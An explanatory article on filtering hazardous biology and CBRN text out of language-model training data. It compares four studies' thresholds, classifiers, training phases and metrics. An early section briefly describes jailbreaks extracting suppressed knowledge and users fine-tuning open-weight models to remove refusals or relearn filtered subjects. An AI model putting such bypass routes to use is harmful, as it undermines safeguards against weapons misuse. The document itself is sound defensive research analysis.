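# Why data filtering results depend on implementation details, and why they are hard to compare across studies

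## What is data filtering, and which choices does it involve?

Data filtering is the removal of selected text from a training corpus before a developer trains a model on it. Developers filter out duplicates, private information and toxic language, among other things. In AI safety, the term often means filtering to keep a language model from learning a particular subject, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens, without making the model worse at everything else. How well this works can depend on details that seem minor, and researchers handle those details so differently that their main results are not directly comparable.

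### How a model comes to know a subject

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it. During pretraining, the developer runs the network over a very large body of general text, often trillions of tokens. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights so that the model would have given the actual next token a slightly higher probability. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts the text, so lower is better. For leading models, this phase takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. The model learns some virology the same way it learns some cookery,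 without anyone selecting facts for it to remember, because the training text covers the subject and knowing the subject makes that text easier to predict.

A shorter phase follows, which researchers call annealing or midtraining. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the data shift from general web text to a smaller, higher-quality mixture with more code, science and reasoning, while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) falls quickly to near zero. Annealing matters for filtering because developers add text such as scientific papers at this point, and these are a likely source of dangerous technical knowledge. Post-training comes last and turns the raw model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

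### Preventing a capability and suppressing one

Developers would rather their models did not know about some subjects. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, describes the worry that people outside government could use a capable model for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Developers usually address dangerous knowledge after a model has learned it. They train the model to refuse dangerous questions during post-training, and may add separate classifiers that block suspicious prompts and replies. Both measures suppress a capability but leave the knowledge in the model, so a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the safeguard) can sometimes extract it. The safeguards are weaker for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can delete the classifiers and fine-tune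 the model (train it a little further) until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Unlearning methods try to remove the knowledge itself by further training the finished model. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it.

Filtering aims to prevent a model from learning unwanted knowledge by keeping the text out of its training data, so ideally there is nothing to suppress later. *Deep Ignorance*, an article from EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, uses bomb-making as an example: a model without the relevant knowledge would be of little use to a bomb-maker, even if it never refused a request. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a capability the model never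 learned "cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". That is correct, but a user can still teach the model the missing subject by fine-tuning it on relevant papers, or paste a paper into the prompt and ask about it. To judge how well filtering holds up against fine-tuning, one needs to know how much further training on the missing subject the filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one, and whether an attacker would do that much.

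Most of the public evidence comes from four studies:

- O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), the paper behind the EleutherAI article, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, with and without text on hazardous biology.
- Chen, Tucker and colleagues, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (August 2025), working at Anthropic, removed text on CBRN weapons and trained pairs of models to see the effect.
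- Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.
- Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), a group with several members from the UK AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the data of models that read protein sequences instead of prose.

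### The chain of decisions

A developer has to make most of the decisions behind a filter before seeing any effect on a model. The first are the target domain, which is the subject to remove, and the retained domain, which covers the subjects on which the model should stay as good as before. (Several papers call these "forget" and "retain".) The two are hard to separate because so much science is dual-use. A chapter on viral vectors helps a gene therapist and could conceivably help someone who wants to cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues took their definition from an existing test of hazardous biology. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the target because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show a signal on truly dangerous subjects, and they treated biology as the closely related subject to retain. Maiwald and colleagues varied the breadth of the target. They defined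 six nested sets, from influenza A alone up to all viral proteins plus their close non-viral relatives, and trained separate models with each of the four broadest sets removed.

These targets are all bodies of knowledge, but filtering can also target a propensity, a tendency to behave a certain way, such as producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works less well for propensities, since a model doesn't need precise facts to write an insult.

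A definition alone is of little use to a machine, so the developer also needs examples of text labelled as on or off target. O'Brien and colleagues had 24,453 papers that the makers of their chosen test had already labelled as relevant, and 66,360 on general biology. Because nearly all the labelled material was scientific papers, and the web also contains lecture transcripts, news stories and exam questions, they had one language model rewrite papers in those forms and another label about 75,000 web documents. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents and generated their own. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful answered hazardous questions, and the ordinary version answered harmless ones in chemistry and biology. The protein researchers had an easier task, because a public taxonomy database records which proteins come from viruses.

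Once the developer has examples, they build a tool to find similar text among hundreds of millions of documents. The crude tool is a blocklist, a list of terms that count against a document. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from the hazardous papers, then dropped those that appeared too often in ordinary biology, which left 6,178. A document fails if it contains two or more of them. This string matching takes very little compute, but the list includes "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses", so the many harmless pages that mention both also fail.

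A classifier is a model, usually a small one, that scores a text by how likely it is to contain the targeted content. Unlike a blocklist, it can take context into account, but it costs more to run. Chen and colleagues tried six methods, from string matching to asking a large Claude model about each document, and judged the large model too expensive to run on a whole corpus. A developer can also use a blocklist to flag suspicious documents and then a classifier to clear the harmless ones.

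A score is not yet a decision. The developer sets a threshold and removes whatever scores above it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter goes through 1,000 documents, of which 100 are on target:

| | Filter removes it | Filter keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| On target (100) | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Harmless (900) | 60 false positives | 840 true negatives |

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are on target, here 90 out of 150, or 60%. Recall is the share of on-target documents that the filter flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.72, and is high only when both are high. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives, which leave on-target documents for the model to learn from, but adds false positives, which remove documents the model should have had.

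Precision also depends on how rare the target is. If the same filter, with the same error rates, is run over a million documents of which only 1,000 are on target, it will flag 900 of those along with 66,600 harmless ones, and its precision will drop to about 1.3%. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the sample it was measured on.

The studies also chose their thresholds by different rules. Rathi and Radford chose the threshold with the best F1 on a held-out sample. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and chose a threshold that removed about 5% of their annealing data. Chen and colleagues filtered at several thresholds and compared the resulting models.

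A filter can remove a whole document or only the flagged tokens. Removing whole documents is simple but wasteful, since a long page on public health may be discarded because of one paragraph. O'Brien and colleagues split documents that were too long for their classifier into chunks and discarded the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold, which gave longer documents more chances to be removed. Rathi and Radford's token filters keep the rest of the document. In one version, loss masking, the flagged tokens stay in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces the flagged tokens, so the model is never exposed to them, but the text has gaps.

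Developers also choose which phase of training to filter. They can filter the pretraining data, the annealing data or both, and can use a different filter for each. The *Deep Ignorance* models were trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and only 50 billion in annealing, but half of the annealing data is instruction-style text, scientific papers and encyclopaedia articles. A developer who filters only the pretraining data leaves this richer material unfiltered.

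Another choice is whether and how to replace the removed text. If the filtered model trained on less text, any loss of ability might be due mainly to the shorter training rather than the missing subject. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered corpus from a larger pool, so that both models in a pair saw the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for slightly more than one full pass through their data to reach the same total of 550 billion tokens. In one set-up, they also replaced the text removed from the annealing data with documents that the blocklist had caught but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of science about the same. The choice of replacement probably matters, because approved biology papers should help the model keep the neighbouring knowledge, while random web text would dilute it.

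To test the filter after training, researchers need an unfiltered baseline, which is a second model trained in the same way on the same corpus but without the filter. EleutherAI argues that when only the data differs, researchers can attribute a gap between the two models to the filter. A filtered model's score alone is weak evidence, since a small model may do badly on virology even without a filter.

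The common test for hazardous subjects is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of four-option questions that *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced. Publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so WMDP covers knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of dangerous knowledge. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, counts 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The test has known weaknesses, and some researchers prefer cloze scoring, which compares the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the options.

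A model with no relevant knowledge should score about 25% by guessing, so Chen and colleagues subtract 25 points from both models' accuracy before dividing the filtered model's result by the unfiltered baseline's. If the baseline scored 45% and the filtered model 35%, the retained fraction would be 10/20, or one half. Researchers test the retained domain separately, often with MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects.

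### Sensitive results and missing details

Developers make seven of these decisions before training starts: the target, the labelled examples, the detector, the threshold, the unit, the phase and the filler. Even two options for each would allow 128 different filters, and the sure way to learn what one of them does is to train a model on its output. For O'Brien and colleagues, a single model took about five days on a large cluster, and the pretraining for the whole project ran under a $476,000 compute contract. Casper and colleagues, whose paper has the same two lead authors, note that developers may discover a bad filter only at the end of such a run. Researchers therefore vary a few of the decisions and settle the rest by judgement, so strictly speaking their result applies only to that combination. Casper and colleagues write that filtering "may be sensitive to implementational details".

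Comparing one study with another is harder still, because researchers report effects in different units and nobody has a way to convert between them. O'Brien and colleagues report accuracy on subsets of WMDP, and Chen and colleagues report the retained fraction. Rathi and Radford lead with a compute slowdown, which is how many times more training compute a filtered run needs to reach the same loss on the target domain as an unfiltered run. Maiwald and colleagues measure, among other things, loss on held-out viral proteins and the cost in dollars of restoring it.

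The information needed for a conversion is often missing too. Chen and colleagues describe their model only as medium-sized. According to Casper and colleagues, companies that mention filtering in a model card, the document that accompanies a released model, often leave out how much data they removed and how much compute the filtering used. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' public statements in 2025 and found none with precise details of what the developer had filtered, how, or how it had evaluated the result.

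## How much do the threshold, the number of stages and the training phase matter?

The best evidence on these choices comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained a separate model with each of several filters and kept the rest of the training the same. Using one filter stage or two made little difference in either phase of training. The threshold seems to have mattered more, although the scores behind that finding are in a model card, not the paper.

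### The models and their data

All the models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on the same amount of text, with ten times as much in pretraining as in annealing. The pretraining corpus is a version of DCLM, a large collection of English web pages, and contains 409,935,485 documents. The annealing mix contains about 89 million documents. Half of its tokens come from additional DCLM pages, 23% from scientific papers, and 17% from Flan, a collection of instructions and questions with their answers. Most of the rest come from Wikipedia and StackExchange.

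O'Brien and colleagues designed this mix partly to help the unfiltered model do well on WMDP's biology questions, so it included more science than the recipe they were following. They also trained only long enough for the unfiltered model to pass 50% on those questions, and spent the rest of their budget on filtered models. That seems a sensible use of limited money, since a filter can't prevent a model from learning what it wouldn't have learned anyway. But it left them with a weak baseline, which scored 53% on the full question set, while Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of similar size from Meta, scored 72%.

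### One stage or two

The single-stage filter is the blocklist on its own. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents.

The two-stage filter starts with the same blocklist, then runs a classifier on each document the blocklist flags. O'Brien and colleagues made the classifier by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to labelling text, on 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier gives each document a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers set the threshold at 0.0105 for most of their models.

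About 91% of documents pass the blocklist and never reach the classifier. The classifier can restore harmless documents that the blocklist flagged, but it can't catch hazardous ones that the blocklist missed. So the two-stage filter removes a subset of what the single-stage filter removes, and raising the threshold makes that subset smaller. The comparison is unusually clean because each step from the strictest filter to the laxest only adds text back. But every filter misses the hazardous documents that the blocklist misses, so the comparison is a poor guide to how a quite different detector would perform.

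Compute is hardly a reason to prefer one filtering stage over two. Running the classifier over the flagged pretraining documents took about 0.2% of the compute needed to train a model, and the whole two-stage pipeline, including generating and labelling examples for the classifier, took 0.83%. The choice between one stage and two is about how much borderline text to keep.

### What the paper calls its filters

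O'Brien and colleagues use "weak" in two senses. In an appendix, "strong" means single-stage filtering and "weak" means two-stage filtering, and each word describes one training phase at a time. In the main text, "Weak Filter" means a hybrid that uses single-stage filtering in pretraining and two-stage filtering in annealing. The model with weak filtering in both phases is therefore not the "Weak Filter" model.

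| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Name in the main text | Name in the list of released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stage | Single-stage | Strong Filter | End-to-end strong |
| Single-stage | Two-stage | Weak Filter | Strong pretraining, weak annealing |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | None | End-to-end weak |
| Two-stage | Single-stage | None | Weak pretraining, strong annealing |
| Two-stage, threshold 0.5 | Two-stage, threshold 0.5 | None | End-to-end extra weak |

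A researcher trying to check the main "Weak Filter" result could easily download the end-to-end weak model by mistake. They might not notice, because the two models' average scores on hazardous biology are 30.38% and 30.50%.

### Four filters with nearly the same result

O'Brien and colleagues trained a model for every combination of single-stage and two-stage filtering in the two phases. They measured what they call proxy knowledge by averaging each model's score on 868 multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP with its score on 1,076 cloze questions from the same source. Guessing gives about 25% on each set. The last column below averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading.

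| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | Average proxy knowledge | Average general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| Single-stage | Single-stage | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% | 55.53% |
| Single-stage | Two-stage | 33.99% | 26.77% | 30.38% | 57.88% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.25% | 25.74% | 30.50% | 57.37% |
| Two-stage | Single-stage | 36.75% | 25.19% | 30.97% | 56.22% |

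Filtering lowered average proxy knowledge by about nine points, and the choice among the four filters changed it by about one point. The filtered models kept between 33% and 41% of the baseline's accuracy above chance.

This counts against the idea that filtering is highly sensitive to implementation. A team that had picked any of the four combinations would have reached the same conclusion about whether filtering works, and nearly the same estimate of how well. This part of the evidence does not support the warning from Casper and colleagues that implementation details may matter.

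Even the one-point spread may be noise. There is only one model per combination, and the paper reports two different scores for the Strong Filter model on the multiple-choice questions, 35.37% in the grid and 34.68% in another table. With fewer than 900 questions, chance in which ones were included could also account for a gap of a point or two.

The pattern inside the grid looks like noise too. On average across the two pretraining filters, moving from two-stage to single-stage filtering in annealing lowers the cloze score by 1.4 points and raises the multiple-choice score by 1.4 points. It is hard to see why removing more biology would make a model better at multiple-choice questions about biology. The model with single-stage filtering in both phases has the lowest proxy knowledge, which fits O'Brien and colleagues' conclusion that single-stage filtering lowers it most, but the filtered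 model with the highest proxy knowledge also had single-stage filtering in annealing.

The gap is larger in the general-knowledge column, where the Weak Filter model beats the Strong Filter model by more than two points, but most of that gap comes from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores range from 47% to 54% across the five models. According to EleutherAI's model card, the unfiltered model scored 63% on LAMBADA before annealing and 47% afterwards, so scores can change a lot for reasons unrelated to filtering. Without LAMBADA, the five general averages are between 58.3% and 59.2%. Single-stage filtering in annealing may still slightly reduce performance. Both models that used it scored about 43.2% on MMLU, while the baseline scored 44.9% and the other two filtered models scored 43.9% and 44.8%.

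All four filtered models score within two points of chance on the cloze questions, so a better filter could hardly have lowered the scores further. All four filters are also aggressive by design. The grid is good evidence that one aggressive filter does about as well as another, but a developer who wants to remove much less text needs a different comparison.

### Most of the effect comes from pretraining

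Every filtered model in the grid had filtering in both pretraining and annealing, so the grid can't show which phase mattered more. EleutherAI's model card helps because it also gives scores for three of the models at the end of pretraining.

| Pretraining filter | Average proxy knowledge before annealing | After annealing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.16% | 39.66%, with unfiltered annealing data |
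| Single-stage | 29.47% | 29.90% or 30.38%, depending on the annealing filter |
| Two-stage | 29.12% | 30.50% or 30.97%, depending on the annealing filter |

The gap was about eight points before annealing and between 8.7 and 9.8 points after it. Most of the effect thus came from the pretraining data. This is perhaps surprising, given how much of the annealing mix is scientific papers, but pretraining used ten times as much text.

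Annealing raised the unfiltered model's average by 2.5 points and the filtered models' averages by 0.4 to 1.9 points. Some of the unfiltered model's gain probably doesn't reflect new biology knowledge. Its multiple-choice score rose from 38.25% to 42.97%, but its cloze score rose only from 36.06% to 36.34%. The annealing mix contains millions of questions with answers, and training on them may have made the model better at multiple-choice tests. If so, the annealing filter had little biology knowledge to keep out.

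The two-stage pretraining filter also did slightly better than the single-stage one at this point, although it removed less text. This also suggests that differences of a fraction of a point mean little in these experiments.

These scores don't show the effect of filtering only one phase, because none of the 18 models that EleutherAI lists was trained that way. Suppose a developer filtered the pretraining data with the blocklist and then annealed on unfiltered data. If annealing added the same 2.5 points as it did for the baseline, the model would score about 32%, and most of the benefit would remain. But annealing could well add more, because much of the hazardous biology in the annealing papers would be new to the model. Filtering only the annealing data looks less promising. The unfiltered model already scored 37.16% when annealing began, and keeping out further papers would not remove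 what it had learned from earlier ones.

The first of these experiments would take fairly little compute. O'Brien and colleagues have released both the filtered models from before annealing and the unfiltered annealing mix. A full training run took them about 15,600 GPU-hours, and annealing accounts for one eleventh of the tokens, so this experiment should take roughly 1,400 GPU-hours. The result would be useful to any company that anneals a filtered base model on its own scientific data.

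### The threshold made more difference

The extra-weak model's training data is filtered in the same two stages as the end-to-end weak model's, in both training phases, but with a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.0105. If we read the classifier's scores as probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 removes a document only if it is more likely than not to contain the targeted content, whereas at 0.0105 a chance of just over 1% is enough.

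The blocklist alone removes 8.42% of 409.9 million pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million. Adding the classifier at a threshold of 0.5 reduces this to 0.94%, or about 3.9 million, so the filter keeps almost nine in ten of the documents that the blocklist flagged.

| Filter in both phases | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed | Average proxy knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
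| None | 0 | 0 | 39.66% |
| Two-stage, threshold 0.5 | 3.9 million (0.94%) | 1.8 million (2.02%) | 33.70% |
| Two-stage, threshold 0.0105 | Between 3.9 and 34.5 million | 4.4 million (4.96%) | 30.50% |
| Single-stage | 34.5 million (8.42%) | 8.3 million (9.36%) | 29.90% |

The paper describes the extra-weak model without giving its scores, and O'Brien and colleagues mark its results as "Not Included" in their online list of released models. The scores are in EleutherAI's model card, and they allow what seems to be the most informative comparison in the project. The extra-weak model's average is 3.2 points higher than that of the end-to-end weak model. That is three times the spread of the entire grid, and no other change to the filter made as much difference. This time, scores rose on both kinds of question when the threshold was raised, from 35.25% to 38.02% on multiple-choice and from 25.74%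 to 29.37% on cloze. With one model at each threshold and about a thousand questions in each test, this is suggestive rather than conclusive.

One can also take some encouragement from the extra-weak model. It removed about a ninth as many pretraining documents as the blocklist alone and still achieved 6.0 of the 9.8 points. Counting both phases, its 5.7 million removed documents lowered proxy knowledge by about one point per million. The further 37 million that the single-stage filter removed lowered it by about a tenth of a point per million. (These are counts of documents. Long documents are more likely to contain two blocked terms, so the share of text removed is probably higher.)

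Removing documents that the classifier rates as probably harmless can help, likely because a model picks up much of its knowledge from many documents that each contain a little of it. A later experiment fits this explanation. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 80,000 annealing documents with the highest classifier scores, and the models learned less than they did from the same number of tokens from the papers behind the WMDP questions. Even the highest-scoring documents in the annealing mix are therefore a fairly dilute source of this knowledge.

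In their article on the project, O'Brien and colleagues write that the results moved them towards thinking that "underfiltering is a more common concern than overfiltering". The extra-weak model's results support this view. Keeping the additional text raised proxy knowledge by three points without clearly improving general ability. MMLU rose by 0.2 points, while the general average fell by 1.5. However, these tests contain few questions on the biology closest to the target, where one would expect overfiltering to do the most harm.

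### How they chose the threshold

O'Brien and colleagues did little further tuning once they had a threshold that removed about 5% of the annealing documents. They write that more tuning might have improved their results, but that they wanted to reduce the risk of overfitting. This worry is reasonable, because if they had trained models at twenty thresholds and reported the one with the lowest WMDP score, that score would have been partly luck. But it leaves results for only two thresholds, 0.0105 and 0.5. A threshold of 0.1 might do as well as 0.0105 while removing much less text, or it might do no better than 0.5.

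The choice would also be hard for another team to copy. The 0.0105 threshold would not make sense for a different classifier, because its scores will be spread differently. Copying the 5% is not much better, because the right share depends on how much of the corpus is about the target. At a threshold of 0.5, the same classifier removed about twice the share of documents in annealing as in pretraining, presumably because the annealing mix contains more science. Rathi and Radford's rule of choosing the threshold with the best F1 avoids this problem, but it gives about equal weight to missed documents and needless removals, which may not be right for a developer who is mainly worried about misuse.

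The blocklist also has thresholds. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled papers were in hazardous ones. They chose 40% by testing several values on labelled documents, but did not train models to compare those values. They also did not train a model with a blocklist that required three terms in a document instead of two. Every filter in the project begins with the blocklist, so changing either threshold would have altered all of them.

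*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training steps that push a model away from medical knowledge, and tests this on models of up to about a billion parameters. The paper notes that its experiments did not systematically vary the quality of the classifier, so it is unclear how much false positives and missed subtopics affect the method.

### What replaces the removed text

To match the baseline's training length, O'Brien and colleagues mostly repeated some of the remaining text. If the removed documents were of average length, a model with the single-stage filter would have trained on about 9% of its remaining pretraining text twice, and the extra-weak model on about 1%. Repetition on this scale is probably harmless, but the models with stricter filters had more repeated text as well as less biology.

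The exception is the Weak Filter model's annealing data, in which documents that the classifier had approved replaced the removed ones. The Weak Filter and Strong Filter models therefore differ both in how much text the annealing filter removed and in what replaced it. The Weak Filter model scored 1.6 points higher on MMLU. That could be because it lost fewer harmless documents, because the replacements added scientific text, or by chance.

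The source of the replacement documents could also matter. Approved documents from the annealing mix would have stayed in it anyway, so using them as replacements trains the model on them twice. Approved documents from the pretraining corpus would be new to this model, because the single-stage filter had removed them earlier.

With this kind of filler, a hazardous document that the classifier wrongly clears joins the pool of replacements, so the model may see more text like it than it would have without any replacement. The Weak Filter model has the highest cloze score of the four filtered models in the grid, at 26.77%, as one would expect if this had happened, but the difference is small enough to be noise.

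Measuring the filler's effect would require training two models with the same filter but different filler, which O'Brien and colleagues did not do. Chen and colleagues avoided repetition by drawing from a larger pool, but their filler contains only as much science as the filtered pool does. Two teams that applied the same filter to the same corpus but used different filler could therefore report different performance losses in neighbouring subjects.

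## Does a more accurate classifier make a better filter?

Training a language model to test a filter is expensive, so developers usually compare classifiers on labelled documents first and filter with one that scores well. This shortcut is reasonable if the labelled documents resemble the training corpus and the filters being compared remove similar amounts of text, but it can mislead otherwise. At Anthropic, adding the best-scoring classifier to a filter made the filter worse.

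### How Anthropic compared its classifiers

The six methods that Chen and colleagues tried for finding text on CBRN weapons fall into five kinds.

| Method | How it detects a harmful document | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A language model trained on labelled harmful and harmless text scores the document | A small model |
| Prompted classifier | A language model reads a written description of prohibited content and flags documents that match it | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model |
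| Holdout loss | Two models predict the document, and it counts as harmful if the one specialised in CBRN text does much better | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| FastText | Learned weights for words and word pairs add up to a score | Far less compute than the small model |
| Named entities | String matching measures how densely listed names occur | Almost no compute |

They tested these on the documents written by versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using WMDP for the harmful questions and MMLU for the harmless ones. The prompted classifier did best, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. The researchers did not score the named-entity list this way because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm.

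They scanned the corpus with the fine-tuned classifier, which took much less compute to run. They also tried adding the named-entity list in one variant and the prompted classifier in another.

### The threshold sweep

For each filter and threshold, Chen and colleagues plotted how much hazardous knowledge the filtered model kept against how much useful ability it kept. They measured this as the retained fraction for multiple-choice tests, and as 2 minus the ratio of the filtered model's perplexity to the baseline's for prose and code (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text). On both scales, 1 means no change from the baseline.

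An overly aggressive filter did most of its damage to chemistry and biology, so the researchers compared the three filters on those subjects. The fine-tuned classifier did about as well alone as with the named-entity list, but adding the prompted classifier made the result clearly worse. That filter did not lower hazardous knowledge, and models trained with it scored slightly higher on WMDP than the unfiltered baseline.

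The researchers therefore chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. At a threshold of 0.939, it removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy on WMDP, with no significant loss on any of the five tests of useful ability. Across all the thresholds tested, scores on four of the five seemed unaffected by any harm from filtering. Scores on the fifth, maths, improved at some thresholds and got worse at others. There is no obvious reason why removing text on weapons would do that, so the maths results probably show how noisy such curves can be.

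The sweep also shows that F1 does not fully describe a filter. The same classifier had a single published F1, but it produced a different trade-off at each threshold.

### Why the second step may have failed

Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones they used to test the classifiers. This is plausible, because every test document was a model's answer to an exam question, while the web is full of forum threads, news stories and badly scanned papers. The prompted classifier may also have had an advantage on the test, because it ran on the model that wrote the harmless documents, and a closely related model wrote the harmful ones. Chen and colleagues also suggest that harm may be hard to define in a prompt, and that a fine-tuned classifier can learn the nuances from labelled examples.

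How they combined the classifiers could also have mattered. They describe the named-entity list as "parallel flagging", which suggests that a document was removed if either method flagged it. They call the other variant a "2-step classifier". Because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is expensive to run, it probably rechecked only what the small model had flagged, and a document was removed only if both flagged it. If so, the filter's recall could not exceed that of either classifier, and lowering the small model's threshold would not have removed a hazardous document that Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to flag.

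An example shows how much such a second step should reduce recall. Suppose a classifier flags 94% of on-target documents and 6% of harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its F1 is 0.94, like that of the fine-tuned classifier. If it scans 100,000 web pages, of which 500 (0.5%) are on target, it flags 470 of those and 5,970 harmless pages, so its precision is about 7%. Suppose a second classifier, which flags 96% of on-target documents and 4% of harmless ones, then checks the flagged pages, and that the two make their mistakes independently. About 451 on-target pages and 239 harmless ones remain flagged, so precision rises to about 65% while recall falls from 94% to about 90%.

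| | First classifier alone | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| On-target pages removed | 470 | 451 |
| On-target pages kept | 30 | 49 |
| Harmless pages removed | 5,970 | 239 |
| Precision | 7% | 65% |
| F1 on these pages | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| F1 on a balanced test set | 0.94 | 0.95 |

In this example the second step lowers recall from 94% to 90%. A filter that catches 90% of hazardous documents should still have a large effect, so the need for agreement can't explain Anthropic's result if the classifiers made as few mistakes on real documents as on synthetic ones. The two explanations work best together. The prompted classifier must have missed many more hazardous documents in the real corpus than its score on the synthetic test implied, and the two-step design (if the filter was built that way) meant that each miss put a document back into the training data.

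The experiments by O'Brien and colleagues also fit this account, since their second stage clearly weakened the filter only at the higher threshold, where it let many more documents through.

None of this explains why the models with the two-step filter scored above the baseline. The difference may be noise. The unfiltered model in the main comparison scored only 8.7 points above chance, with a reported error of 0.4 points. An error of that size in one model's accuracy changes the retained fraction by almost 5%. If the filter removed little that mattered, the filtered model was in effect trained on another sample of the same corpus, and its retained fraction could have been above or below 1.

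The named-entity list is easier to explain. If it worked in parallel, it could only have caused more documents to be removed. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned classifier was already catching much of the harmful text that contained those names.

### What F1 leaves out

On the web pages in the worked example, the two-step filter has more than five times the F1 of the single classifier because it removes thousands fewer harmless pages. But it also leaves 19 more hazardous pages in the training data, an increase of 63%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a model can learn from each hazardous page and how much it would lose without the harmless ones, and F1 measures neither. On the balanced test set, the difference between the filters is barely visible, with scores of 0.94 and 0.95.

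Anthropic's chosen filter was probably much more precise than the first classifier in the example. Chen and colleagues read a sample of the flagged documents and found that it matched the content they wanted to remove. If the filter's precision had been 7%, about 13 in 14 of the flagged documents would have been harmless, and the researchers would surely have noticed. But reviewing flagged documents can only reveal false positives, because false negatives are among the documents the filter kept.

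### The blocklist's precision and recall

O'Brien and colleagues scored their blocklist on two test sets. The first contained scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The second also included web pages from the pretraining corpus, which Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had labelled.

| Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and rewrites | 58.28% | 98.02% | 0.73 |
| The same, plus web pages | 44.02% | 98.21% | 0.61 |

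The blocklist's precision fell entirely because of which pages the researchers added. They took all 7,664 from pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so the 1,027 on-target pages automatically counted as true positives and the 6,637 harmless ones as false positives. Adding these counts to the results for the papers gives exactly the reported precision of 44.02% and recall of 98.21%. The fall is therefore not evidence that the blocklist raises more false alarms on web pages than on papers.

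If the pages had been chosen at random, the blocklist would have flagged about 645 of 7,664, since it flags 8.42% of pretraining documents, and precision would have stayed at about 57%. The reported precision would have differed by 13 points, even with the same blocklist and labels.

Llama classified only 13% of the added pages as on target, which gives an estimate of the blocklist's precision on the web pages it flags. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents, so this precision suggests that about 1.1% of them are both flagged and on target. That is close to the 0.94% that the two-stage filter removed at a threshold of 0.5.

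Recall on web pages remains unknown. The 98% comes from papers and rewrites, and the blocklist's terms came from other papers in the same collection. A web page that explains a technique in everyday language might contain fewer than two of those terms. No one labelled the pages that the blocklist let through, so missing such a page could not have lowered the measured recall. O'Brien and colleagues infer from the high recall that the filter is likely removing the vast majority of on-target documents. They may be right, but the best evidence is their filtered models' low scores on the cloze questions.

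Comparing the two studies' F1 scores would have led to the wrong prediction about which one reported the larger effect. The blocklist, with an F1 of 0.61, removed about two thirds of its model's above-chance proxy knowledge, while Anthropic's classifier, with an F1 of 0.94, removed about one third. The models, corpora and tests were all different, so this doesn't show that blocklists are better.

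### When better classifiers did make better filters

Rathi and Radford tested this directly by building six classifiers to label medical tokens, and found that the more accurate classifiers made better filters. The weakest used the general-purpose ModernBERT-Large and had an F1 of 0.812 on web text, while the strongest used models they had pretrained for the purpose and scored 0.894.

They then filtered the same corpus with each classifier, setting each threshold to flag exactly 20% of tokens. They trained a series of models, with up to 521 million parameters, on each filtered version. The more accurate classifiers generally made better filters, giving models a better trade-off between predicting medical text poorly and predicting other text well.

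The fixed 20% is an important part of this design. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × true positives / (items flagged + items on target).

All the classifiers flag the same number of tokens, and the number of medical tokens in the corpus doesn't change, so the denominator of F1 is constant. A classifier can raise its F1 only by finding more true positives. Each additional one means one fewer medical token in the training data and one fewer harmless token removed, so a higher F1 means fewer mistakes of both kinds. Anthropic's second step didn't have to keep the amount of flagged text constant. If it only rechecked flagged documents, it also made the filter remove less.

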